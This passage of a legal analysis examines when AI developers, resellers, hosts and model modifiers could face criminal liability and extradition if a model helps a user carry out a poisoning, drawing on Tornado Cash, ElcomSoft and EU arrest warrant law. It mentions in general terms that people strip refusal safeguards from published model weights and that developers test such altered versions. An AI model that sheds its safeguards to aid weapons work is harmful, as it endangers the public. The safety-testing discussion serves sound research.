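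The developer's position depends on its relationship with the reseller. If an authorised reseller's contract lists P as a sales territory, the developer can hardly deny that it sought business there. It might still know nothing about U, because the reseller may send thousands of customers' questions through one account without names. If the contract leaves all safety checks to the reseller and gives the developer no way to review them, that would be useful evidence of carelessness, though probably not of knowledge.

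The developer has a stronger defence if its model reaches P through an unauthorised reseller, like the one that sold Claude in regions where Anthropic does not offer it. The developer never agreed to serve P, and banning the reseller's accounts shows that it objected. It does not become the reseller's partner if the reseller returns a few days later. But if the developer knew for months that a large account was reselling to P and kept taking the money, P could fairly treat the ban on resale as a formality.

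That reseller also used a competitor's model, so U could receive a harmless explanation from one company's model and the dangerous part from the other's, both under the reseller's brand. The reseller's records might be the only way to tell which model produced which part. Without them, P could not prove that a particular developer had helped, even if it could establish where the offence was committed.

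### Does blocking P's users end the tie?

A company that wants to avoid P's law can refuse to serve people in P, but such blocks have never been perfect. Experts advising the Paris court in the Yahoo case estimated in 2000 that Yahoo could recognise about 70 per cent of French users from their internet addresses, and perhaps 90 per cent if it asked the rest to declare their nationality. Today users can hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their connection through another country. Russia blocks Telegram, but people there still reach it by VPN, as AWP's *Apple entfernte kurz Telegram aus iPhone-App-Store* notes.

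If U gets round the company's block and kills people in P, the deaths still happen in P, so a court that locates a helper's offence where the main crime happened will reach the same result with or without the block. Russia has taken a similar view of a block it imposed itself. i24NEWS reports that Russia's security service has accused Durov of facilitating terrorism, partly through a dating bot that is banned in Russia but has millions of monthly users. Russia says its enemies used the bot to recruit saboteurs. The case is weak support for a territorial claim, because the Kremlin also regards Durov as a Russian citizen and critics see the charges as part of a campaign to control the internet.

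Blocking users in P helps the company much more if P's courts ask whom it meant to serve. Töben wanted German readers and Sheppard quoted English postage, whereas this company turned away customers in P. The block is also evidence that the company was careful.

How much the block counts in the company's favour depends on how seriously the company took it. If U's connection appeared to come from F but he paid with a card from a bank in P, wrote in P's language and asked about shops in its capital, the company had good reason to suspect he was in P. Missing one account among millions is weak evidence that the company didn't take the block seriously. A company that advertised in P while its terms of service excluded P would deserve no credit for the exclusion.

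P has a practical reason to give weight to genuine blocks. In *Regina v Perrin* (2002), an English obscenity case, the Court of Appeal considered the objection that applying every country's law to a web page could make the strictest law apply everywhere, but still held that prosecutors need not show where the major steps in publication took place. Where countries' rules differ, such as on how much testing a model needs before release, a company can avoid following the strictest rules everywhere by blocking users in the countries that impose them. This works for P's rules only if P's courts respect the block. If they ignore it, the company has little reason to turn away paying customers in P.

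That reasoning is weak if the company's staff learn that U is in P and making a poison but leave his account open, because they then know that the block is not keeping him out.

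## What changes when model weights are published?

The developer in Case B gave up control over who uses its model when it published the weights. It will tell a court in P that it never dealt with U, the user, and had no way to stop him. P's prosecutors will answer that the developer created that situation by publishing the weights.

### From the developer to the user

Suppose that in January 2026 the developer in F uploads its weights to an American company's repository for sharing models. In March, a man in a third country alters the model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, and uploads his version under a new name. In June, a company in a fourth country begins selling access to the altered model. In 2028, U subscribes from P and uses the model's answers in an attack.

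| Who | What they did, and where | What they probably knew | What they could still do in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trained and published the model in F | That people remove safeguards, but nothing about U | Ask the repository to delete its copy |
| Repository | Stored the files in the United States | Little, unless someone had reported a file | Delete its copies |
| Man who altered the model | Removed the safeguards in a third country | That his version would answer dangerous questions | Delete his upload |
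| Host | Ran the altered model in a fourth country | How it advertised the model, and perhaps what U asked | Close U's account |
| User | Attacked people in P | The whole plan | Stop |

The developer will argue that it did not cause the deaths, because all these other people acted freely. Whether this argument succeeds depends on the charge. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a man prepared a syringe of heroin for someone who injected himself and died. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the supplier had not caused the death, because the other man freely and knowingly chose to inject. U's choice to kill was just as free, so a court that followed *Kennedy* would probably reject a charge that the developer itself killed anyone.

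An accomplice charge is different, because an accomplice is by definition someone who helps another person do something that person has freely chosen to do. In *Jogee*, the UK Supreme Court recognised an exception for an overwhelming later act that nobody in the accused's position could have contemplated. A developer that publishes weights in 2026 can hardly claim that a stranger's removal of the safeguards was such an act, because people remove them routinely.

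The alteration matters more as a problem of proof. Altering a model can also add knowledge to it, so U may have relied on knowledge the original lacked. P would need to test both versions to learn whether the original could have given the same answer.

P's case against the man who altered the model depends on why he did it. Many people remove a model's refusals because it will not discuss medicine or help with a crime novel. If he advertised his version to would-be poisoners, P could probably prove that he wanted to help them. The host is in much the same position as the company in Case A, except that it chose a model it knew would not refuse.

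German courts have a rule for everyday business help that separates these people fairly well. A helper who knows that the other person is set on a crime is guilty as an accomplice. If he only thinks a crime is possible, he usually is not guilty, unless the risk was so high that he was in effect backing someone plainly inclined to commit it. A host that read U's messages could be guilty under this rule. The original developer almost never would be, because it had no particular person in mind.

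The repository has the best defence of the businesses in the chain. Until 2023, Dutch law protected a communications intermediary that stored or transmitted other people's data, if it obeyed a prosecutor's order to make the data inaccessible. Alexey Pertsev, a developer of the cryptocurrency tool Tornado Cash, claimed this protection at his trial. The Court of East Brabant (2024) rejected the claim because he had built software for moving cryptocurrency anonymously and did not run a communication service. A repository that stores other people's files has a better claim to such protection than a developer that uploads its own.

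### No recipient, no recall and no records

The judges in Van Anraat's case could count the tonnes of chemicals he had shipped and work out his share of Iraq's supply. Nobody can do that for published weights, because anyone who downloads them can make perfect copies and pass them on, and the developer has no record of who runs them. If U had run a copy at home, P might be unable to prove which model U used.

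The developer also made a single decision, in January 2026, to release the weights to everyone, whereas a chemical dealer decides separately about each customer.

Suppose the police in P write to the developer in 2028 and name U. The developer can ask the repository to delete the original file, and the repository may do so within the hour, but U's host will still have its copy. Under English law, an accomplice can escape liability by withdrawing before the crime, but he normally has to tell the others clearly that he is withdrawing. A publisher can't give that notice to people it cannot identify.

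P might argue that the developer must at least reduce a danger it created. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep holding a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had done nothing about the fire. But Miller could have called for help and saved the house. A duty like his might oblige the developer to delete its files, warn people and answer the police, but could not oblige it to retrieve copies from strangers.

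Without a recall, the risk keeps adding up. Take an invented figure of one chance in a hundred each year that a dangerous model contributes to an attack. If the developer runs it as a service and shuts it down after two years, the total chance is about 2 per cent. If copies circulate for twenty years, it is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 per cent.

The yearly chance would change over time. Better models would give a poisoner less reason to use the old one, while new tools might let him get more out of it. English law sets no time limit on prosecuting murder, so an attack in 2045 could lead investigators back to a release in 2026. They would still have to judge the developer by what it knew when it published the weights.

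### What a developer can know before it publishes

Developers can test the effects of the alteration that makes Case B dangerous. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its staff retrained the larger one to be as capable as they could make it at dangerous biology. OpenAI reported that even this version stayed below the level at which the company requires stronger protections. Such a test is much more useful to a court than a record of how often the original model refuses, because U will never see those refusals.

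That reassuring result is more than a year old and applied to one model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that published models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. Anthropic had warned about weapons help from Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A developer that publishes a leading model in late 2026 will therefore struggle to claim that it was unaware of the danger.

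Some safeguards survive publication better than others. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and later training can undo this. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit group, and the UK AI Security Institute filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of a model's training data. In their 2025 results, the model withstood a good deal of later training on such material, though it could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. If a developer relied on refusals alone, P could ask why it trusted a safeguard it knew strangers would remove.

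### Does a file that anyone can download put its publisher under every country's law?

People in almost any country can download published weights. If availability were enough for jurisdiction, one upload would bring a developer in F under the criminal law of nearly all 193 UN member states. Several countries could try the developer for the same release, because international law has no general rule that a trial in one country prevents a trial in another.

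The European Union's top court held in 2010, in a civil case, that a trader does not direct its business at a country merely because people there can open its website. *Pinckney* (2013) was a copyright case about compact discs sold online. There, the EU court held that a national court could hear the claim because buyers in its country could reach the website, but that it could rule only on the damage done in that country.

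One sensible limit suggested by the *Pinckney* approach is that P should be able to punish a release only if an attack, or serious preparation for one, took place on its territory. That would stop countries with no victims and no plot from punishing a release simply because they disapprove of it. It would not help the developer in Case B, because U killed people in P.

A fair rule would also require a link between the developer and P, such as paid support for customers there or a campaign to win users. A licence cannot stop a poisoner, but it can be evidence that no such link exists, because it shows whom the developer meant to supply. Meta's licence for Llama 4, for example, withholds rights from people and companies based in the European Union.

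This second requirement should not apply if the developer knew of a plot or wanted one to succeed. Someone who deliberately helps a poisoner cannot reasonably complain that he did not know which country would prosecute him. If the developer neither knew of a plot nor wanted one to succeed, P's claim against the developer is weak, even if P's courts treat an accomplice's offence as committed wherever the main crime happened.

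### A Russian program and an American pistol

The closest case to this problem is the prosecution of ElcomSoft, a Moscow company whose program removed copying restrictions from Adobe's e-books. Russian law allowed the program. The FBI arrested one of its programmers, Dmitry Sklyarov, in July 2001 after he spoke at a conference in Las Vegas. Prosecutors later deferred the charges against him in return for his testimony and tried the company.

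ElcomSoft argued that American law did not apply to what it had done on the internet. The judge disagreed, because the company had offered the program from a server in the United States, buyers there had obtained copies, and an American firm had collected the payments. In December 2002, a jury acquitted the company. Prosecutors had to prove that it broke the law wilfully, and the jurors were not persuaded.

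The developer in Case B also put its file on an American server, so an American prosecutor could cite one of the same connections. But the developer sold nothing and collected no payments. If P is any country other than the United States, its prosecutors can't rely on the server either.

In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, published files for making a plastic pistol on a 3D printer. The State Department, citing export rules, told the company to take them down, and the company sued. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to let it republish the files while the case continued. The majority gave great weight to the fact that nobody could recall the files if the government later won, and it did not decide whether they were speech.

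The government settled in 2018 by agreeing to allow publication, but several states sued. The files ended up under a different set of export rules, which another appeals court left in force in 2021, and a dispute over New Jersey's own ban continued after that. No prosecutor is known to have charged the company with a crime for publishing the files. The dispute is good authority for stopping a release before it happens, since a court can't undo it afterwards, but it does not make the publisher guilty of what someone later does with a pistol.

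### Tornado Cash in the Dutch and American courts

The two criminal cases about Tornado Cash are more informative about guilt. Tornado Cash users pay cryptocurrency into a common pool from one address and withdraw it at another, which hides where the money came from. Its core is a set of smart contracts (programs that run automatically on a public blockchain) that nobody can now change or remove.

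The Dutch Court of East Brabant convicted Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He had argued that he only made a tool and that the criminals who used it did the laundering. The court answered that the software was more than a tool because it hid the money's origin itself. It also held that neither the user's possible guilt nor Pertsev's lack of control over the coins excused him.

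His best argument was that he could not have stopped the abuse. The judges replied that he should have built in a way to act against it, according to the court's own summary, Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024). heise online's *Crypto money laundering with Tornado Cash* adds that they considered the unchangeable code a deliberate choice by its designers. The founders later handed decisions to an organisation of voting token-holders, but those decisions affected only future versions, so the founders remained responsible for the earlier ones.

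P would like to use this reasoning against anyone who publishes weights, because a developer that cannot recall its model chose a form of release that made recall impossible. The rest of the judgment is less useful to P. Pertsev had discussed thefts in chat groups, where people also mentioned stolen coins going into Tornado Cash, and he kept improving the software until his arrest. He and his co-founders held enough votes to control the organisation, and they stood to profit from a token they had created. The judges also thought Tornado Cash's design suited it to criminal use, which few courts would say of a general-purpose language model.

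Published weights also differ technically from Tornado Cash, which was running on the blockchain and hid money every time someone used it. Weights do nothing until somebody runs them, and in Case B the host ran them. The Dutch reasoning therefore fits an unattended online service better than a downloadable file.

Pertsev has appealed. His lawyer Judith de Boer, quoted in DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026), asks whether someone who cannot change code should be held responsible forever for what others do with it. The Fund campaigns for developers, but the question is fair. Commentary cited in Bijzonder Strafrecht's *Kritiek op vonnis in de Tornado Cash-zaak* objects more narrowly that the judgment does not properly connect what Pertsev knew to what he was doing at the time. That would be a serious problem in a case about weights, where the developer may learn of a plot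 only after its own part is finished. By mid-2026 the appeal court had not scheduled a hearing, though the moderator of a panel on the case hoped for one in 2027.

American prosecutors charged Pertsev's co-founder Roman Storm with conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, launder money and evade sanctions. In August 2025 a jury convicted him on the first charge and could not agree on the other two. The judge, Katherine Polk Failla, had ruled that the licensing offence requires a role in moving money but not control over it, as Fenwick's *Crypto Litigation and Enforcement* (2024) explains. The conviction therefore shows little about when a publisher is complicit in its users' crimes.

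At a hearing in April 2026, Judge Failla asked a prosecutor whether creating Tornado Cash was a crime in itself. He said no, but when she asked about maintaining it, he suggested that it could be. "You were better off before you started talking," she replied, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. The government had argued in writing that Storm deployed, maintained and updated the system and collected millions in fees, knowing that sanctioned hackers were using it. His lawyers cited *Cox v. Sony*, a Supreme Court copyright ruling, to argue that knowing about misuse does not prove an intent to help. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that Failla set the retrial on the two undecided charges for 26 April 2027. Storm's motion for acquittal was still pending in late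 August 2026.

Under the American prosecutors' theory, a developer that publishes weights once and does nothing more is fairly safe from liability. Its risk grows if it learns what the host's customers do and still keeps releasing improved versions, runs the official interface or takes a share of the host's income. In both countries, profit matters mainly as evidence of why the developer continued.

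The Dutch judgment makes it less attractive for a developer to give up control of its product, because the developer can be blamed for having made something it cannot control. An American appeals court drew almost the opposite conclusion from the same code. In November 2024 it held that the government could not place sanctions on unchangeable smart contracts because they were not property, as Crypto Valley Journal also reports. The ruling concerned the government's sanctions powers and did not decide whether Storm was guilty. Even so, American law gives a developer releasing a model a reason to keep its distance after publication, while Dutch law favors keeping a way to intervene, which published weights do not allow.

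### Are weights speech?

Storm also argued that the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution's First Amendment protected his code. Failla rejected this, ruling that the "functional capability" of code is not protected speech, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm to face trial*. A developer of published weights would probably make the same argument, and she would probably reject it too.

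American courts began to consider whether code is speech when the government treated encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, needed a licence to publish his encryption program, and a federal court held in 1996 that its source code, the form programmers write and read, was speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion and the dispute ended without a binding ruling. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that source code is protected, but allowed judges to consider what the code does when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the court accepted that code can be speech but still upheld a ban on a program for unlocking DVDs.

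Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply these rulings to AI. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training and running a model, because engineers write, read and discuss them. They think it probably does not protect weights, because nobody discusses trillions of individual numbers and their function is to instruct a machine. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and read the appeal decision in *Bernstein* as holding that object code is unprotected. That reading goes too far, because the panel dealt only with source code and left object code undecided.

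A developer can reasonably argue that weights can be speech even though people cannot read them. People cannot read the numbers in a digital film either, but the film is plainly speech once a machine plays it. Researchers also examine weights with software and publish what they find, so weights carry information between people. *The disappointing denial of Tornado dev's motion to dismiss*, by Coin Center, a group that lobbies for cryptocurrency developers, relies on *Sorrell* (2011) to conclude that courts should stop separating functional code from expressive code. In *Sorrell*, the Supreme Court treated the sale of data about doctors' prescriptions as speech without asking whether the data expressed anything. Coin Center's conclusion overstates *Sorrell*, which did not involve software that carries out a task and did not overrule *Corley*.

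Winning this point might not protect the developer. Mark and Scher note that courts have repeatedly upheld limits on software because of what it does, whether or not they called it speech. One court allowed the prosecution of an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor. If a court found that a restriction on weights targeted their content, the government would have to show that it had a compelling reason and that the rule was narrow. Mark and Scher, who favour restricting dangerous models, think the government could show this. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups even in peaceful methods of settling disputes.

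*Holder* is a stronger precedent against the host than against the developer. The Supreme Court stressed that the material-support ban covered help given to foreign terrorist groups or in coordination with them, and that it left people free to speak independently. A developer that publishes weights for anyone to download does not coordinate with any group by doing so.

The decision closest to accomplice liability is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which relatives of three murder victims sued the publisher of a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar the claim, and the publisher later settled. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended criminals to use the book. If the developer had no similar intention, free speech gives it a strong additional argument against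 being treated as U's accomplice.

All of this binds only American authorities. If P is France or Japan, its judges will apply their own country's protection for expression, and European human rights law expressly allows limits on expression to protect national security and prevent crime. If P is the United States, a developer in F might have to rely on the right of Americans to receive what it published, because the Supreme Court has held that foreign organisations acting abroad have no First Amendment rights of their own.

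### Open science or supply to everyone?

The best argument for the developer is that publication lets other people check, use and improve its work. With the weights, a university can test the company's safety claims without the company's permission, and a hospital can run the model without sending patients' records abroad. Like the developer, the publisher of a microbiology textbook does not choose its readers, keeps no log of them and cannot recall copies. It knows that some readers may mean harm, yet nobody calls it an accomplice. If these features made a publisher guilty, publishing much of science would be a crime.

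P can compare the developer to a pharmacist who leaves the poisons cupboard open in the street. The pharmacist has supplied everyone, including the customer he would have turned away, and it is no defence that he selected nobody. A model also does more of the work than a textbook, because it can find the mistake in a user's procedure and answer the next question. The developer could have kept many of the benefits of publication by giving the weights to vetted laboratories first, or by waiting until it had tested an altered version of the model.

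The pharmacist comparison shows that a careless release is wrong, but not that the developer took part in U's attack. The pharmacist would be guilty of leaving poison where anyone could take it, but few courts would convict him of a murder he knew nothing about.

That judgment should depend partly on how much the release adds to the danger. If ten equally capable models are already online, an eleventh makes little difference to what a poisoner can do, so publishing it is hard to call reckless. Publishing the first model that gives novices substantial help with a pathogen is easier to call reckless, especially if the developer had retrained a copy and seen what it could do. P could then argue conditional intent under a Swiss-style law, though the argument would fail if the managers had honestly expected the difficulty of the laboratory work to prevent an attack.

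## Could the accused be brought to trial?

The developer in Case B lives and works in F, so a charge in P is not enough to bring them before a court there. P would usually ask F to extradite the developer, and F's own double criminality requirement would then apply.

### How courts compare the two countries' laws

A court can check double criminality by comparing offences or by comparing conduct. If it compares offences, it looks for a mismatch between the legal ingredients of P's offence and those of its own. If it compares conduct, it decides whether the acts alleged in the request would be a crime under any name if they had happened at home. The UK Supreme Court's *El-Khouri (Appellant) v Government of the United States of America (Respondent)* (2025) explains that Britain's highest court chose the conduct test in 2008, partly because comparing ingredients had long delayed extradition.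 Nearly all common-law countries use the conduct test. The request is therefore not weakened if P calls the crime "promoting biological weapons" and F calls it "assisting murder".

Joseph El-Khouri avoided extradition from the United Kingdom to the United States even though both countries punish insider trading. American prosecutors accused him of making nearly $2 million by trading on inside information he had bought about mergers of US companies. He lived in the United Kingdom and traded through a broker there, and his only alleged act in the United States was paying for an associate's hotel room. The lower courts approved his extradition because his trading had probably affected American markets. In February 2025 the UK Supreme Court reversed them, holding that only the place where the accused physically acted matters at this stage of an extradition case.

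When the accused acted outside the state requesting extradition, British judges must ask whether Britain would claim the power to try him if the facts were reversed. The principle is to allow other states the jurisdiction that Britain claims for itself "but no more". In El-Khouri's case, the judges imagined a trader in the United States using an American broker to bet on British companies. British insider-dealing law would not have covered that trader, so the court discharged El-Khouri.

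Suppose F is the United Kingdom and an executive in London approved the release of the model in Case A. P's courts may treat her offence as committed in P, but a British court would treat her acts as done in London. It would then reverse the facts and imagine an executive in P whose model helped a poisoner in England. If P charges her as an accomplice to murder, its extradition request would probably succeed, because English courts already try people who helped from abroad with a crime in England. If P charges her with adding to someone's nuclear capability, the request might fail, because the British offence covers acts abroad only when a UK person does them. If she is a citizen of P, the request might still succeed if the court reversed her nationality too and treated her as British. The Supreme Court did not need to decide in El-Khouri's case whether a court can do that.

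### Why a request in Case B could fail

Suppose P has copied the Swiss law on promoting weapons work. The developer's research director in F saw that a retrained copy of the model could help with a pathogen, accepted the risk and published the weights. P charges him with promotion based on conditional intent. P can bring this charge even if F has no matching offence.

F's judges then ask whether the same conduct would be a crime under F's law, which punishes an accomplice only if he wanted the crime to succeed. Nothing in P's request suggests that the director wanted an attack, so the request fails, even though F punishes making biological weapons with life imprisonment.

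P could redraft the request to allege that the director wanted an attack, but it has no evidence of that. It could also charge reckless homicide, if F has a similar offence and P can overcome the problem that U freely chose to kill. But under the rule of speciality, a state may normally try a surrendered person only for the offences covered by the surrender, so P could not have the director surrendered for homicide and then add the promotion charge without F's consent.

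### Abedini's arrest in Milan

An attempt to extradite an engineer over weapons technology ended in January 2025, and the official reason was double criminality. Italian police had arrested Mohammad Abedini Najafabadi, an Iranian, at Milan's Malpensa airport on 16 December 2024 on an American warrant. According to the US Department of Justice, his company made the navigation system of a drone that killed three American service members in Jordan in January 2024.

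Italy's justice minister, Carlo Nordio, was still waiting for a formal extradition request on 9 January, according to Iran International's *Italy says no US extradition request for Iranian detainee yet*. Three days later he asked the Milan appeal court to revoke Abedini's arrest. LaPresse (2025) reported that his ministry could find no Italian offence matching the charge of conspiring to violate an American sanctions statute. The ministry also saw no evidence for the charges of supporting a terrorist organisation. It considered it clearly established only that Abedini made and traded technology with possible, but not exclusively, military uses. The court released him the same day, according to ANSA's *Abedini released early Sunday morning* (2025).

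The case is weak authority on the law because no judge independently assessed double criminality. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Italian Minister Requests Revoking of Arrest of Detained Iranian Businessman* notes that Italian courts must follow the minister's request to revoke an arrest. Iran had detained an Italian journalist, Cecilia Sala, three days after Abedini's arrest, and freed her shortly before his release. ABC News' *Italy's justice minister seeks to revoke the arrest of an Iranian* reports that Italy's prime minister described a "diplomatic triangulation" with Iran and the United States over Sala. P could expect similar bargaining if F's government valued its AI company or wanted something from P.

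Extradition can depend as much on the choice of charge as on politics. When American prosecutors asked Canada to extradite Meng Wanzhou, finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei, they accused her of deceiving a bank about business in Iran. In May 2020 a Canadian judge held that this could be fraud under Canadian law, although Canada had no matching sanctions. Meng went home in September 2021 after a deal with the prosecutors, so she never stood trial. P could take the same approach if an executive had lied to investors in P about the model's safety tests, but it could then normally try the executive only for the lie.

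### The European Arrest Warrant

Within the European Union, judges rather than ministers decide on surrender, and they skip the double criminality check for many serious crimes. Article 2(2) of the Council of the European Union's *Council Framework Decision of 13 June 2002 on the European arrest warrant* (2002) lists 32 categories of these crimes. An offence qualifies if the law of the state issuing the warrant places it in one of these categories and sets a maximum sentence of at least three years.

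The list does not name biological or chemical weapons. If P and F are both member states, P's prosecutors would have to fit an AI model's help into a category written for something else.

| Listed category | When it might cover the help | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | P's law treats the help as a terrorist offence | U may be a poisoner with a private grudge |
| Murder and grievous bodily injury | P charges the developer as an accomplice to deaths or injuries | Police may have stopped U before he hurt anyone |
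| Trafficking in weapons, munitions and explosives | P's law treats technical help as trafficking | Neither an answer nor a file of weights is a weapon |
| Trafficking in nuclear or radioactive materials | The developer helped U to obtain material | Knowledge is not material |
| Crimes within the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court | U's attack was a war crime or a crime against humanity | Many peacetime poisonings are neither |
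| Computer-related crime | P's law makes this kind of help a computer crime | The phrase more naturally suggests hacking or online fraud |

Murder is the safest choice when people have died, because P can charge the developer as an accomplice without needing a special weapons category. After a failed plot, terrorism fits best if U had a political aim. Careless assistance is much harder to fit into a listed category. If the maximum sentence were one year, as under the Swiss negligence provision, the offence could not qualify for the list. For charges outside the list, F may require double criminality.

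F has two more grounds for refusal, even when the charge is on the list. Under Article 4(7)(a), it may refuse if its law treats the offence as committed wholly or partly in F, where the developer trained and released the model. Under Article 4(7)(b), it may refuse if the offence was committed outside P and F's law would not permit prosecution for the same offence committed outside F. In Case C, suppose U attacks people in a third country and P charges the employee because she is its citizen. If F's law on assisting weapons work does not apply to offences committed abroad, F's court may refuse to surrender her. Both grounds are optional for member states.

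A Belgian association challenged the list as too vague to satisfy the principle of legality. In *Advocaten voor de Wereld* (2007), the Court of Justice of the European Communities rejected the challenge because the list creates no offences. The issuing state's law defines the crime and the penalty, and that law must be clear enough for people to know what it forbids. The Court also rejected a complaint of unequal treatment, holding that the seriousness of the listed offences and the trust between member states justified dropping the check for those offences and keeping it for others.

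The ruling largely leaves the argument about fair warning to P's court instead of F's. An executive may have to make that argument after her surrender, while jailed in P. The Court also did not fully answer the objection that someone who never left F or sought business in P may have had little reason to read P's law.

### Surrender between the EU and Britain

Britain left the European Arrest Warrant system when it left the EU. The Trade and Cooperation Agreement that replaced it, as published by the Council of the European Union, again makes double criminality the general rule. Britain and any member state can drop the rule for nearly the same list of offences, but only if both agree.

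Sixteen EU member states, including France, Italy and the Netherlands, have offered to drop the double criminality test, according to *Notifications made by the European Union to the UK under Part Three*. The European Union's *Notifications under Part Three*, published in December 2025, left those offers unchanged. The British government's list, *Notifications made by the UK to the European Union under Part Three*, updated in January 2026, contains no matching offer for arrest warrants. *The UK-EU Trade Agreement*, a commentary by the law firm Peters & Peters, explains that Parliament had already removed the automatic waiver from British law. Based on those notifications, a French request for a developer in London would normally have to pass the test.

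The agreement makes an exception for terrorism, and for people who intentionally contribute to certain crimes by a group, including murder, knowing that they are helping the group's criminal activities. The exception might cover a company that knowingly kept serving an armed cell, but it would cover one that helped a lone poisoner only if the case met the agreement's definition of terrorism. Britain and the member states can also still refuse requests on the two territorial grounds in the European Arrest Warrant rules. For acts outside the requesting state, the *Extradition Act 2003* requires British judges to reverse the facts for European requests too.

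### States that keep their own nationals

Germany, France, Sweden and six other member states do not surrender their nationals to Britain, according to the European Union. France extends this protection to anyone who was French at the time of the act. Austria and the Czech Republic surrender a national only if that person consents. Within the EU, a state cannot refuse a warrant for prosecution solely because the suspect is its national, but F can require P to send its national home to serve the sentence.

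China and Russia do not extradite their citizens. China's rule matters for Case B because Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have published the weights of many models. Such a rule would protect the employee in Case C only if she is a citizen of F as well as P.

States that refuse to extradite a national often agree to consider prosecuting him themselves. Under the EU-UK agreement, the refusing state "shall consider instituting proceedings", which is weaker than the duty in some terrorism treaties to submit the case to prosecutors. A trial in F would avoid the problem of nationality, and F would have jurisdiction because its developer acted there. But F's prosecutors can only charge offences under F's law. If F has no crime of reckless assistance, P's extradition request fails for lack of double criminality, and F cannot bring that charge either.

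F's prosecutors may also lack evidence. Britain's financial regulator investigated El-Khouri before the Americans charged him, and concluded that it could not prove a case because it had no participant who could describe the scheme. After the extradition failed, he was most likely to be tried if he travelled abroad.

### Arrest during travel and trial in absence

When an executive from F visits a third state, T, P can ask T to arrest and extradite her. T's judges will normally compare P's charge with T's law, so it doesn't matter that F allows what she did. Even if she is safe at home, she could be extradited from a country whose law on promoting weapons is as broad as P's. Police stopped Abedini as he was passing through an airport, and Durov, Telegram's founder, just after he landed at one. The risk of arrest may keep an executive inside F for years, which is a penalty even if P never convicts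 her.

Some states can try the accused in her absence. American courts normally cannot start a criminal trial without the defendant present, but Dutch courts can. In November 2022, a court in the Netherlands convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian of murdering the 298 people aboard Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, because they helped deploy the missile system that shot it down. The court sentenced all three to life in prison, but none was in Dutch custody.

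P would still need another state to hand over a person it had convicted. Under Article 4a of the European Arrest Warrant rules, F may refuse to surrender her unless she clearly knew the trial date and the possible consequences of staying away, instructed a lawyer who defended her, accepted the verdict or can obtain a full retrial. A summons sent to the company's press office would not be enough to show that she knew. The EU-UK agreement has similar conditions.

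A conviction does not remove the double criminality requirement either. Belgium convicted Cando Armas, in his absence, of helping to run a people-smuggling network from London. In 2005 Britain's highest court held that his offence qualified for extradition because part of the conduct had taken place in Belgium. The developers in Cases A and B took no physical action in P, so a British court would still have to reverse the facts.

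### Charging a company that has assets in P

Prosecutors do not need to arrest anyone to try a company, which can appear through its lawyers. If P's law allows a court to convict companies, P can collect a fine from the developer's bank accounts or from money that customers in P owe it. A company with a large business in P would probably defend the case rather than abandon the market. The original developer in Case B gave its weights away and may own nothing in P. Even if it has a subsidiary there, P cannot simply take the subsidiary's money to pay the parent's fine, because the two are separate legal persons.

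Property abroad can be easier to reach than people. Britain has offered to drop the double criminality requirement for requests to freeze or confiscate property linked to listed offences that carry at least three years in prison, and a Council of the European Union document records a reciprocal offer on behalf of member states. A British court might therefore have to check double criminality before surrendering an executive, but not before freezing her company's account over the same offence.

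Confiscation usually covers the proceeds of a crime or things used to commit it, so it may yield little in Case A, where the company earned only U's subscription fee. The host in Case B could lose more if much of its income came from customers who wanted a model without safeguards.

### Developers who work for a state

Immunity is an obstacle if F's government built the model. The International Court of Justice held in 2002 that a serving foreign minister is immune from the criminal courts of other states, and the same protection covers heads of state and government. An engineer in a government laboratory does not have this protection, but she may still be immune for her official acts, because they count as the state's own, unless F waives the immunity.

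The UN's International Law Commission has proposed that immunity for official acts should not cover crimes such as genocide, war crimes and torture. Its list of exceptions does not include promoting a biological weapon in peacetime. A government scientist could therefore be harder to prosecute than a private company's employee who did the same work.

A private company does not become immune by selling its model to a ministry. It is less certain whether a state-owned company is immune. In 2023 the US Supreme Court held that the American statute on foreign states' immunity did not protect Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank, from prosecution over sanctions on Iran. In 2024 a lower court rejected the bank's remaining claim to immunity because its conduct was commercial. Selling chatbot subscriptions is similarly commercial, but running a secret model for F's defence ministry is not.

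### Getting the evidence out of F

In Case A, P needs U's conversation records and the company's internal tests and emails, most of which are probably in F or on rented servers in a third state.

P also has to identify the exact version of the model, because companies change hosted models and their standing instructions often. Even the right version may not repeat an answer, since models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose it gives the dangerous answer in one attempt out of twenty. If investigators ask the same question twenty times, the chance that they never see that answer is

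0.95²⁰ ≈ 36 per cent.

Failing to reproduce the answer is therefore weak evidence that U never received it, and a reliable log is much stronger evidence of whether U did. In Case B, if investigators find the file that U's host ran, they can compare its digital fingerprint with those of published versions.

Logs may disappear before prosecutors can obtain them. Under the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, one party can ask another to preserve data for at least 60 days while the requesting party prepares a full request. For the computer crimes defined in the convention, the other party may not require double criminality before preserving the data. It may reserve the right to require it for other offences, which could include weapons offences.

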